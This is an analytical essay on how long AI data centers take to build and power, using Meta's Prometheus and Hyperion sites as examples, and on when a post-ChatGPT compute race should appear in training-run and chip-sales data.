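In July 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Meta had been planning Hyperion for over a year, so the decision dates from mid-2024 at the latest. Meta first announced a $10 billion investment. In July 2026 it raised this to more than $50 billion and the planned computing capacity to 5 gigawatts, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The increase is a separate decision with its own delay. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn expects the full campus to be complete in 2036 (Li, in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*).

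The Hyperion figures below come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026.

| | Prometheus | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 14 April 2022 | 20 December 2024 |
| First capacity | October 2025 | end of 2028 (projected) |
| Time between the two | 42 months | 48 months |
| H100-equivalents in operation | 536,000 (August 2026) | 0 |
| Projected H100-equivalents | 1,164,000 in July 2028 | 5,240,000 at the end of 2029 |
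| Power for computing at that point | 1,022 MW | 2,064 MW |

Prometheus was hardly faster than Hyperion when measured from the first land clearing. Its reputation for speed comes from what Meta added in 2025 and 2026.

### What the tents saved

The tents are light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no backup diesel generators. Patel and colleagues describe them as an imitation of xAI's approach in Memphis. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* states that they take months to build instead of the traditional four years. Satellite images support this, showing roofs on five tents by January 2026, about seven months after crews began clearing their site.

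So far, however, most of the capacity has come from other buildings:

| Date | Newly in operation | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | first building | 87,000 |
| 18 January 2026 | five more buildings | 419,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | four tents | 536,000 |
| 30 November 2026 (projected) | eight more tents | 770,000 |
| July 2027 (projected) | last of three buildings run by Vantage | 989,000 |
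| July 2028 (projected) | last six tents | 1,164,000 |

The four working tents account for 22% of the August total. They stand next to a new gas plant, Socrates South, and looked structurally complete in May, while the plant was still under construction. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from four of the six tents there (67%) and showed that turbines making up about 69% of the plant's capacity were running. These shares are similar, so Meta seems to have switched on the tents as power became available.

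The last six tents may have to wait much longer for power. They looked finished in August 2026, but they depend on a third gas plant that is not due until the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI calls its date for these tents conservative. If that date is right, the tents will have stood unused for almost two years, and Meta could have built them more slowly without delaying their use.

This also affects the reliability of estimates from satellite images. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, enough to make it the largest AI data center in the world. The October estimate for May is 419,000, which is too few to make it the largest. The earlier estimate apparently included tents that had roofs and cooling equipment but no electricity. Measured AI's article similarly reports that Meta has reached 1 gigawatt, but that figure includes rented capacity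 elsewhere in the region, and Epoch's estimate for August is less than half a gigawatt of computing power.

### How a data center gets a grid connection

A company that wants a large power supply first applies to the local utility, stating where, when and how much power it needs. The utility's engineers then simulate the grid with the new customer on it, usually at times of peak demand and with an important line or power plant out of service. If a line would overload or the voltage would fall too far, they work out which upgrades would prevent it. The result depends on the other applicants, so the engineers may have to repeat the study if one of them withdraws or changes its plans.

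Next, the company and the utility agree on who pays. The utility orders transformers and circuit breakers, acquires land and permits for new lines, and builds or enlarges the substations. Finally, crews test the equipment that disconnects a faulty section and switch on the supply, often in stages. If the region has too few power plants, somebody must build more, and each new plant needs its own connection study.

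The equipment can take longer than everything else. The IEA estimates two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines. If the study takes one year and the transformers take three, a utility that orders them after the study receives them four years after the application. Ordering them when the application is filed would save a year, but someone would have to pay for them even if the study shows that the site needs different ones.

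Waiting times vary a lot by place. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility for northern Virginia's large concentration of data centers, warned that new large sites could wait up to seven years. For power plants, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from connection request to operation, compared with less than two years for projects completed in 2008. These figures cover only completed projects, and most requests are withdrawn.

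In March 2023 AEP Ohio, the utility for the New Albany area in central Ohio, stopped signing agreements with new data centers because its transmission lines could not carry all the power that developers wanted. The pause lasted more than two years. In July 2025 the state's regulators approved rules requiring large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. More than half of the requested power had evidently been for projects whose developers were unwilling to pay for power they didn't use, so the requests had been inflated much like the chip orders of 2023.

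Meta's first buildings in New Albany predate the pause. For later ones, it rented from companies that already had power and also generated its own.

### Ways around the queue

According to Patel and colleagues, Meta turned to on-site gas when the local grid could not keep up. The pipeline company Williams is building two 200-megawatt plants beside the cluster. The plan for the first lists 30 machines of four models, half of them piston engines. Large turbines are more efficient, but a buyer who combines small machines from several manufacturers doesn't have to wait in one manufacturer's queue. xAI's turbines in Memphis served the same purpose.

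On-site gas saved less time in Ohio than in Memphis. The first plant was only partly running in August 2026, more than a year after the plans became public, and the third will take until 2028. This fits the IEA's doubt that on-site gas is faster at scale.

Workers had installed batteries next to Socrates South by March 2026. As at Colossus, batteries can smooth a cluster's swings in demand and cover a short interruption, but they need another power source to charge them, so they cannot supply a run that lasts for months. Diesel generators are also unsuitable for a long run, because a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit under the Clean Air Act, and Epoch AI calculates that generators large enough for a gigawatt could reach that limit within hours.

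The easiest way around the queue may be to use less power when demand peaks. Grids are built for peak demand and have capacity to spare most of the time. A data center that agrees to cut its consumption sharply for 1–5% of the time, or 4 to 18 days a year, can therefore get power that would otherwise be unavailable. Even if all 18 days fell within a training run, the company would lose less than three weeks, compared with years of waiting for a new line. Patel and colleagues think Meta may already have to stop some work at its tents on the hottest summer days. The drawbacks are that expensive chips stand idle and the utility must trust the customer to reduce its demand when asked.

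### Hyperion's power plants

For Hyperion, Meta chose a site more than three times the size of Central Park, with room for very large buildings. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) reports that three of them will use 400 megawatts each, more than any other data center building in the world. The site is not in a business park with spare power, so the utility, Entergy Louisiana, has to add power plants and transmission lines.

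Regulators approved three gas plants in 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus* describes them as combined-cycle units, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine. This gets more electricity out of the gas, but the plants are bigger and more complicated than the ones in Ohio. Two of them, totaling 1,508 megawatts, will be next to the campus, and Entergy expects them to run by the end of 2028. The third, at another site, should follow in 2029.

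In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more gas plants. Fortune (2026) reported that all ten plants together would have a capacity of 7.5 gigawatts and enlarge Louisiana's entire grid by more than 30%. According to Li, Entergy asked regulators that month for permission to build further gas, solar and storage facilities. Meta has also promised to fund about 240 miles of transmission lines. These additions are for the larger campus and will not bring the first chips into use any sooner.

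Forecasts for Hyperion have moved back by about a year:

| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Patel and colleagues | over 1.5 GW of computing power by the end of 2027 |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI | first phase in January 2028 |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI | 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1 January 2028 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | 2.8 million at the end of 2028, 5.2 million at the end of 2029 |

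The change reflects Epoch AI's new assumption that the chips will have to wait for the gas plants. The buildings were not the cause, since three were complete by September 2026 and several others were nearly so. Epoch AI expects 1,117 megawatts of computing power at the end of 2028, and the two plants beside the campus can generate 1.35 times that much, close to the factor of 1.3 that a data center typically needs to cover cooling and other equipment.

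Hyperion might get some power before the end of 2028. If the transmission lines are ready first, Entergy might be able to send some from its existing plants, and Meta could bring in small generators as it did in Ohio. With three buildings standing empty, Meta has a strong reason to try. But a site of more than a gigawatt would need several times the capacity of Socrates South, and Meta would have to compete with other customers for small turbines.

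### How late are other projects?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when several of the largest American sites would reach a milestone. Epoch's later estimates for five of them show how well those forecasts held up. A 1-gigawatt milestone refers to power for the whole site, including cooling. For Prometheus, this corresponds to about 770 megawatts of power for computing, which the site is currently scheduled to reach between January and April 2027.

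| Site | Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | first phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month |
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW | February 2026 | mid-June to 1 July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Stargate Abilene | 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |
| Prometheus | 1 GW | May 2026 | early 2027 | 8–11 months |
| Hyperion | first phase | January 2028 | end of 2028 | 11 months |

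All five sites slipped, and the two longest delays are at the sites where finished buildings are waiting for gas plants. Five sites are a small sample, and they belong to some of the richest companies in the world, so smaller developers may do worse. Some of the slippage is forecasting error rather than construction delay. Epoch AI says that its data on building speeds dates each milestone to the earliest point at which a site should have reached it, so its forecasts will more often be too early than too late.

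Developers can also scale back their plans. Crusoe reduced its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch AI. Such a project may open on time with half the expected capacity.

Local opposition is a growing obstacle, but its effect on the largest sites is harder to measure. According to a June 2026 Wallstreetcn headline, more than 300 American localities had data center bans in place or looming. In Louisiana, consumer groups fear that Hyperion's power plants will raise household bills. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025) also mentions environmental concerns about the gas plants. Meta responded by promising to pay for the plants, and in June 2026 the state ordered new rules to protect residents from such costs. None of this seems to have slowed Hyperion, which has the governor's support. Opposition probably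 matters more for projects still awaiting permits, which would supply chips for training runs around 2028 or later.

### Has Meta trained a frontier model at Prometheus?

It is not publicly known which frontier training run, if any, has used Prometheus or Hyperion. The best candidate is Muse Wonder, which Meta released on 12 October 2026. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the model as the next step on the company's "scaling ladder", which suggests a larger training run than before. Meta's quarterly results (2026) quote Zuckerberg calling it "our first frontier model", although Llama 3.1 405B also required one of the largest training runs of its time.

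The dates fit. Prometheus had 419,000 H100-equivalents from January 2026, nine months before the release. If all of them ran for 90 days at 35% of their peak, they would perform:

419,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP

That is more than the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But Meta also needs chips for recommendations and advertising, and Prometheus is spread across several sites. Kan and colleagues count 27 data centers on six campuses, one of them at least 75 kilometers from the rest. In pretraining, the chips must constantly exchange results. A signal takes 1 to 10 microseconds to travel within one section of a data center, but at least 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 kilometers away. Kan and colleagues therefore expect pretraining to stay within one region of the network, while reinforcement learning can easily use several. Meta could also have trained the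 model elsewhere. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed about 170,000 H100-equivalents at Meta's site in Temple, Texas, available since December 2025.

If Meta used Prometheus for Muse Wonder, and the buildings were among those it leased in the second half of 2024, the model came out 21 to 27 months after Meta decided to lease them. This would be similar to Astra's delay in Abilene.

More computing capacity would not have saved Meta's previous attempt at a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which failed in 2025. Patel and colleagues blame flaws in the model's design, a switch to poorly cleaned data in the middle of the run, and a lack of leadership. Meta then spent billions of dollars on a new research team. The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, three months after the large increase in computing capacity at Prometheus, but was behind two openly available Chinese models on most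 benchmarks.

### Why Hyperion cannot affect a training run before 2028

Even on the old schedule, Hyperion's first chips would have started running in January 2028. A 90-day training run would have ended around the end of March, about 45 months after a decision in mid-2024. On the current schedule, the same run would end around the end of March 2029, about 57 months after the decision and 76 months after ChatGPT's launch.

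More money would not have shortened the delay much. Meta could pay for more construction workers, but its buildings are already ahead of the power supply. It could train for 60 days instead of 90, which would save one month. Only an earlier power supply or a different site would save a year.

A 90-day training run on 2.8 million H100-equivalents at 35% of peak throughput would use about 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP, eleven times the estimate for Astra. A dataset that ends in December 2026 would not include such a run, although Meta committed to the project two and a half years earlier.

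The limit applies to Hyperion's buildings and power plants, not to everything Meta paid for in 2024 and 2025. The leases in Ohio led to working capacity within about a year and a half. Meta can also install chips ordered for Louisiana at any site with spare power. In Iowa, it leased a one-gigawatt data center, and Kan and colleagues report that the entire data center went from an empty site to being under construction within a year. How soon it can train a model will again depend on when it gets electricity.

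## The delays compared, and when a race effect should appear

Companies seldom publish the date of a spending decision, so most dates in the table's second column are substitutes, such as the start of construction or a large chip order.

| Model | Decision | Chips or site ready | End of training | Release | Total delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2021 | spring or summer 2022 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 17 |
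| GPT-4.5 | June 2021 to January 2023 | April 2023 | probably September 2024 | February 2025 | 20–39 |
| Gemini Ultra | early 2023 (pooling of chips) | already in use | by December 2023 | February 2024 | at most 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | October 2022 | by April 2024 | April to July 2024 | July 2024 | 18–21 |
| Grok 3 | January or February 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 | February 2025 | 10–12 |
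| GPT-5.5 | May to October 2024 | September 2025 | March or April 2026 | April 2026 | 17–23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | May to October 2024 | December 2025 | August or early September 2026 | September 2026 | 22–27 |
| Muse Wonder, if trained at Prometheus | mid-2024 to early 2025 | January 2026 | by October 2026 | October 2026 | at most 27 |
| A 90-day run at Hyperion (projected) | mid-2024 | end of 2028 | March 2029 | – | 57 |

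The Muse Wonder row is the least certain of those for released models. Meta may not have used Prometheus, and if it did, the decision could be either the leases of late 2024 or a later change of plan. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Prometheus started as a conventional data center and that the plan changed in early 2025. The model came out about 20 months after that change.

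### Why the delays differ

Most of the variation in these delays comes from the wait for hardware. Google did not have to wait for the chips behind Gemini Ultra. xAI waited seven or eight months, OpenAI waited 14 to 19 months for the first two buildings in Abilene, and Meta will probably wait four and a half years at Hyperion. The time from working chips to a trained model varied less, from four months for Grok 3 to 17 months for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had to redesign after a failed test.

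Nearly all the finished runs also relied on something that already existed or was on order. Google had its TPUs, Meta had the chips it had ordered for Reels, and xAI had an empty factory. Abilene had a substation, and GPT-4.5 probably ran in a building that Microsoft had started in 2021. Hyperion's lack of such a head start explains its 57 months better than its size does.

The median total delay is about 20 months, excluding the two Meta projects whose runs are uncertain or in the future. That is probably too low for the whole industry, because a five-year project that began after ChatGPT's launch cannot have produced a model yet. A table updated in 2029 will show longer delays even if companies do not build any slower.

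### The usual estimate of 18 to 36 months

People in the industry often assume that it takes 18 to 36 months to obtain chips, a building and power and then train a model. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), citing a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, gives 12 to 18 months as the typical construction time. In 2024, the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated 18 to 24 months for construction, plus the 6 to 12 months that developers already needed to train a model. Adding the shortest construction and training times gives 18 months, and adding the longest gives 36.

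Abilene fits the usual estimate, and so does Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta didn't build a new site to train it. Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 were much faster, and Hyperion will be much slower. The estimate is therefore reasonable for a new building with power nearby, but not as an average for every way of enlarging a training run.

### Does a larger project take longer?

Epoch AI has estimated lead times for investments of different sizes:

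| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

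From the first row to the last, investment rises by a factor of 10,000, or four tenfold steps, and the lead time rises by four to five years. Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase adds around a year, but this is a rough rule. Near the end of the same article, Epoch AI says it is plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months "instead of 8 months", without explaining how eight months relates to its earlier figure of a year.

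Small differences in this number matter because the delays accumulate. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware when Epoch AI wrote the article, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035. Adding a single year for each tenfold increase would have moved it by less than two years. The shift is larger because investors wait for the returns on each step, so a delay in one step also delays every later one.

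The argument applies to a company's whole stock of chips rather than its largest run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training.

Epoch AI considers several objections to its forecast of a slowdown. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if they could use better benchmarks, or a reliable way of predicting revenue from scale, to estimate earlier what a larger model would earn. Companies can also shorten lead times, as xAI did in Memphis, or apply for permits before they have the money. A government could pay for everything at once, as in the Manhattan Project, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI does not expect any of this to shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown, but it accepts that the slowdown could be milder than its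 main estimate.

The cases support the objection about faster construction more than Epoch AI's reply suggests. Three sites reached roughly the same size at very different speeds. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents 15 months after land clearing began, and Abilene had 1.0 million after 29 months. Amazon's Indiana site, built for Anthropic, had 0.8 million after 32 months, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The 17-month gap between the fastest and slowest is more than Epoch AI expects a tenfold increase in scale to add. Size does affect construction time once a site needs its own large power plants, as at Hyperion. For smaller sites, the choice of location and the willingness to take legal risks seem to matter more than size.

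### Spending that arrives in pieces

Economists have studied this kind of delay for decades under the name "time to build". In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Kydland and Prescott (1982) modelled the American economy assuming that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct, so a half-finished factory costs money but produces nothing. They fitted the model to quarterly postwar data and called the fit surprisingly good.

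A later working paper with the same main title, *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1985), estimated a very similar model and reached conflicting results. Its model left much of the variation in investment in structures and equipment unexplained. Data centers and chips fall into those categories, so the general idea of time to build is more useful here than any particular estimate.

A company's spending in one year pays for some chips that work within months and some buildings that open years later. Economists describe this with a distributed lag, in which today's new capacity is a weighted sum of past spending:

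new capacity in year t = w₀ × spending in year t + w₁ × spending in year t−1 + w₂ × spending in year t−2 + …

Each weight is the share of a year's spending that becomes usable after that many years. If everything is eventually built, the weights add up to one. Suppose 20% of spending becomes usable capacity in the same year, 50% in the next and 30% in the year after that, and that a company triples its spending in 2023 from $10 billion to $30 billion a year:

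| Year | Spending | Calculation | New capacity, by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 billion | 2 + 5 + 3 | $10 billion |
| 2023 | $30 billion | 6 + 5 + 3 | $14 billion |
| 2024 | $30 billion | 6 + 15 + 3 | $24 billion |
| 2025 | $30 billion | 6 + 15 + 9 | $30 billion |

Spending triples at once, but new capacity doesn't catch up until 2025. The real weights are unknown and probably have a long tail. According to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, developers had not yet begun construction on 149 data center projects announced in 2023 and 387 announced in 2024. Some of these will open late in the decade and others never will, so the weights on announced spending add up to less than one.

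### A worked example

Suppose that the compute used in frontier training runs grew fourfold a year before the race, and that decisions made in January 2023 raised this to sixfold. Both rates are only illustrations. If the total delay is two years, runs that end before January 2025 still follow the old trend. From then on, the gap between the new path and the old one widens by a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 each year. It reaches a factor of two after:

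ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 years

The twofold gap appears in September 2026. If developers take six months to release their models, it appears in a chart of release dates in March 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

The bend is very hard to see at first because the gap is only 22% after six months, while Epoch AI's most reliable estimates for a single model can be wrong by a factor of three. The gap would not reach a factor of three until September 2027.

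The next table varies both assumptions. Each date is when the gap reaches a factor of two, measured by the end of training.

| Total delay | Growth rises from 4 to 5 times a year | From 4 to 6 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | February 2027 | September 2025 | January 2025 |
| 18 months | August 2027 | March 2026 | July 2025 |
| 2 years | February 2028 | September 2026 | January 2026 |
| 3 years | February 2029 | September 2027 | January 2027 |

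A weak race effect is harder to detect than a delayed one. Another year of delay postpones detection by a year, but if growth rises to five times a year instead of six, detection comes 17 months later.

Assuming a single delay is also a simplification. Suppose a third of spending takes one year to become training compute, a third takes two years and a third takes three. The average is still two years, but the gap reaches a factor of two in December 2025, nine months earlier than in the original example. When spending grows fourfold a year, last year's budget is much larger than earlier budgets, so the one-year projects supply about three quarters of the new compute. The average delay of projects therefore overstates the delay in the compute data, unless a shortage blocks the faster ways of getting compute, as the H100 shortage partly did in 2023.

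### Dates for the four kinds of response

The same method gives a date for each way of responding to a rival. The table counts from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The fourth column gives the dates for a company that waits 18 months before deciding, because OpenAI's partners broke ground in Abilene 18 months after the launch.

| Response | Total delay in months | Training ends, if the company decides at once | Training ends, if it decides 18 months later | Expected effect |
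|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move or rent existing chips | 6–12 | May to November 2023 | November 2024 to May 2025 | one-off jump |
| Buy chips for existing buildings | 12–21 | November 2023 to August 2024 | May 2025 to February 2026 | jump, or a short period of faster growth |
| Build data centers | 18–36 | May 2024 to November 2025 | November 2025 to May 2027 | bend, if construction continues |
| Build large power plants or chip factories | 54–66 | May 2027 to May 2028 | November 2028 to November 2029 | a later bend, or the end of a slowdown |

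In the first row, the lower end of six months allows for preparation and a short run, and the upper end of twelve months comes from Gemini Ultra. In the second row, the lower end assumes Nvidia delivers in half a year, and the upper end is Llama 3.1 405B's delay. The third row uses the industry's usual estimate. The last row adds half a year for installation and training to the four to five years a chip factory takes, and Hyperion's 57 months fall within that range. Upgrading an existing chip factory would be faster, so more chips could reach training runs from about the middle of 2025.

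The third row matters most, because only construction can keep growth high for years. Epoch AI dates the first finished data centers of the AI investment boom to August 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release. If training took four months, the first runs to use them should have ended around December 2024, close to the start of the bend in the worked example.

That date is open to doubt. The largest site in early August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, and according to Epoch AI it already had 79 megawatts in operation in January 2023, so Google must have started building there before the race. Epoch AI also chose mid-2024 as the start of its trend partly because that is when its coverage of data centers becomes dense enough. It has no comparable trend from before then, so its record of the largest sites cannot show whether their growth accelerated in 2024.

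### How earlier forecasts did

In 2024, Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* made a similar forecast. It argued that the next generation of models would need about 300,000 GPUs, ten times as many as before, and that no existing data center could hold that many. Big technology companies had just raised their annual rate of capital spending from $138 billion to $229 billion. Sequoia expected results between late 2025 and early 2026, which would show whether the larger models could earn back their cost.

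Sequoia's forecast was right about the hardware, and even a little cautious. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 471,000 that December. The models took longer. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, but OpenAI apparently pretrained it on older chips elsewhere. The run for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called its largest, used roughly 255,000 H100-equivalents and ended in August or early September, about half a year after Sequoia's window. A site's opening date is evidently a poor guide to when the first large run there will end.

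Sequoia's claim that companies had run out of room in existing buildings was less accurate. Within weeks, xAI was running 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory.

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling, between January and July 2026. None did so on time. Colossus 2 and Abilene were four to five months late, and Prometheus will probably be eight to eleven months late. The figures for the other two sites need converting, because Epoch AI now reports the power available to computing equipment. To get total power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies this figure by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

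New Carlisle had 910 megawatts of computing power on 23 March 2026, or about 1,090 in total, so it was two months late. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, which Epoch AI now calls Fairwater Atlanta, was a borderline case for March. Epoch AI still lists it at 636 megawatts, or at most 890 in total.

Two months is within the margin of error for such dates, but errors in both directions would have made some sites early. These forecasts also covered buildings already visible from space. After the forecasts, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Prometheus took at least twice as long as Epoch AI had expected, and Abilene took about 1.4 times as long. The delay is smaller relative to the whole project, since four months is about a sixth of Abilene's construction time.

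The frequency of such delays is disputed. Sightline Climate said in February 2026 that up to half of the capacity planned for the year could be late, and that 11 gigawatts of it showed no sign of construction. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that satellite images pointed to possible delays at 40% of sites, which the companies denied. One example is the 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle will equip for OpenAI. It was due in the second half of 2026, but by April developers had only cleared six plots and begun work on one of them. Epoch AI now expects the tenth building in November 2028.

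SemiAnalysis agrees that some projects are delayed or canceled but disputes the claim that half of them are. It correctly expected some of the data centers used by CoreWeave, the chip rental company, to open on time. Colossus 2 also grew from 946 megawatts of computing power in June to 1,246 by late November. That increase is about half of an expansion that Epoch AI had projected for February 2027. For the largest sites, adding four or five months to an announced date seems sensible, but doubling the whole construction time would be too pessimistic.

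### Could any result count against a race effect?

A sceptic could object that these calculations make the race hypothesis impossible to test, because its defenders can always explain a missing effect by citing a longer delay. If compute growth does not speed up in 2024, they can say that the data centers were not ready. If it does not speed up in 2026, they can blame unfinished power plants, and after that, unfinished chip factories.

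The objection is fair against anyone who chooses the delay after looking at the compute trend. It is weaker if the delay comes from chip orders, permits and satellite images, because these date the buildout independently of the trend. A late power plant justifies expecting less compute from the site it supplies, but not moving the deadline for every other site. The 18-month wait before construction also needs evidence. OpenAI's partners started that late in Abilene, but Meta and Google already had chips they could use for larger runs in 2023. And if most companies took a year and a half to begin building, competition was not very urgent at first.

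With these rules, several results would count against a race effect:

- Companies did not order more chips or start more data centers in 2023 and 2024 than they had planned before ChatGPT. A sustained race effect on compute has to begin there.
- Growth in the largest runs accelerated before late 2023. A bend that early would have come from decisions made before the race.
- The number of chips in use rose sharply, but the largest runs that ended by April 2026 stayed on the old trend. That date is the end of the construction window in November 2025 plus five months for typical slippage. The race could then have increased investment, but its effect on training compute would have to be small.

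A bend at the right time would not prove that competition caused it, because companies began constructing buildings to meet demand for ChatGPT, and those would have opened at the same time.

The data available in December 2026 can also rule out only a fairly strong effect. If the total delay is two years, the gap has had 23 months to grow, and growth must have risen from 4 to about 5.7 times a year for the gap to reach a factor of two. The required growth rate is 5.1 times a year if the delay is one year and 8.5 if it is three.

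If larger projects take longer, as Epoch AI argues, growth should have slowed without a race, and competition may only have kept it steady. An unbroken trend would then be compatible with a large race effect, so checking whether growth had sped up by a given date could not settle whether the race had an effect. That would require an estimate of how much companies would have built without the competition, which the compute trend alone cannot provide.

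## What the compute data show once the delays are counted

If ChatGPT set off a race, the effects should have appeared first in chip sales, then in the size of the largest data centers, and last in the size of the largest training runs. Chip sales jumped in 2023. The largest data centers may have started to grow faster in 2024, but the evidence is weak. The largest known training runs have grown more slowly since GPT-4 than before it.

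### Chips sold

Chip makers often keep their exact sales secret, so Epoch AI estimates them from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the computing power sold, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the quarterly sales and found that worldwide AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). The 90% confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026).

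A single growth rate turned out to describe these years poorly. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. The January and October results are consistent, because one year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth give the same average:

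(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

Most of the surge came from higher spending rather than better chips. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose about fivefold in the year to January 2024. Since then, Nvidia's AI sales have grown by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year. Multiplying the two (1.7 × 1.49) again gives growth of about 2.5 times a year.

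The surge came about half a year after ChatGPT's launch, when a race effect should have reached chip sales. But the H100 was also new in 2023, and a new generation of chips can raise sales without any race. Epoch AI sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. Epoch suggests the cause may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026.

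Sixfold growth lasted only a year, so it was a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in the growth rate. The series starts too late to show whether 2.5-fold growth is faster than before ChatGPT. If sales would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in 2023, the jump left them 2.4 times as high as they would have been, a lead of about 11 months at that growth rate. Sales would have kept that lead as long as later growth was the same as it would have been without the jump.

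### The largest site

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, when the first data centers of the AI boom were opening. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of ten record-setting estimates. Since each estimate could easily be off by a factor of 1.3 or by three months, it repeated the fit 1,000 times with randomly altered data. The growth rate was 2.3-fold a year at the 5th percentile of the results and 5.1-fold at the 95th, a range that Epoch AI calls illustrative.

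Two of the ten records belonged to Meta's Prometheus, but Epoch AI has since lowered its capacity figures for that site, and by the new figures it never held the record. Without those two records, the same kind of fit gives growth of about 3.5-fold a year. The table omits them and adds the later growth of Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google's site in Papillion | 80,000 |
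| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 1,500,000 (from its power supply) |

New Carlisle, Amazon's site for Anthropic, mostly runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $35 billion. It held the record for a year, apart from about two months in late 2025.

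A larger site elsewhere is possible but unlikely. Although the database covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. The database is most likely to be missing sites outside the United States. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI studied in November, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

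In an earlier study covering 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. The difference between 2.5 and 3.3 may not mean that growth sped up at the predicted time, when the first buildings of the boom opened.

However, the two studies measured different things. A supercomputer is a set of chips linked into one machine, while the newer figure counts every AI chip on a site, even if the owner never uses them all together. Adding another building can therefore raise the newer figure without raising the earlier one. The earlier study also followed a group of leading machines, while the newer one follows only the record holder. The periods overlap, so the earlier rate includes some growth from during the race. Errors in the data could also explain the whole difference, since 2.5 lies within the range of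 2.3 to 5.1. A proper test would apply one definition from 2019 to today, but Epoch AI doubts that its data center records include the largest sites before 2024.

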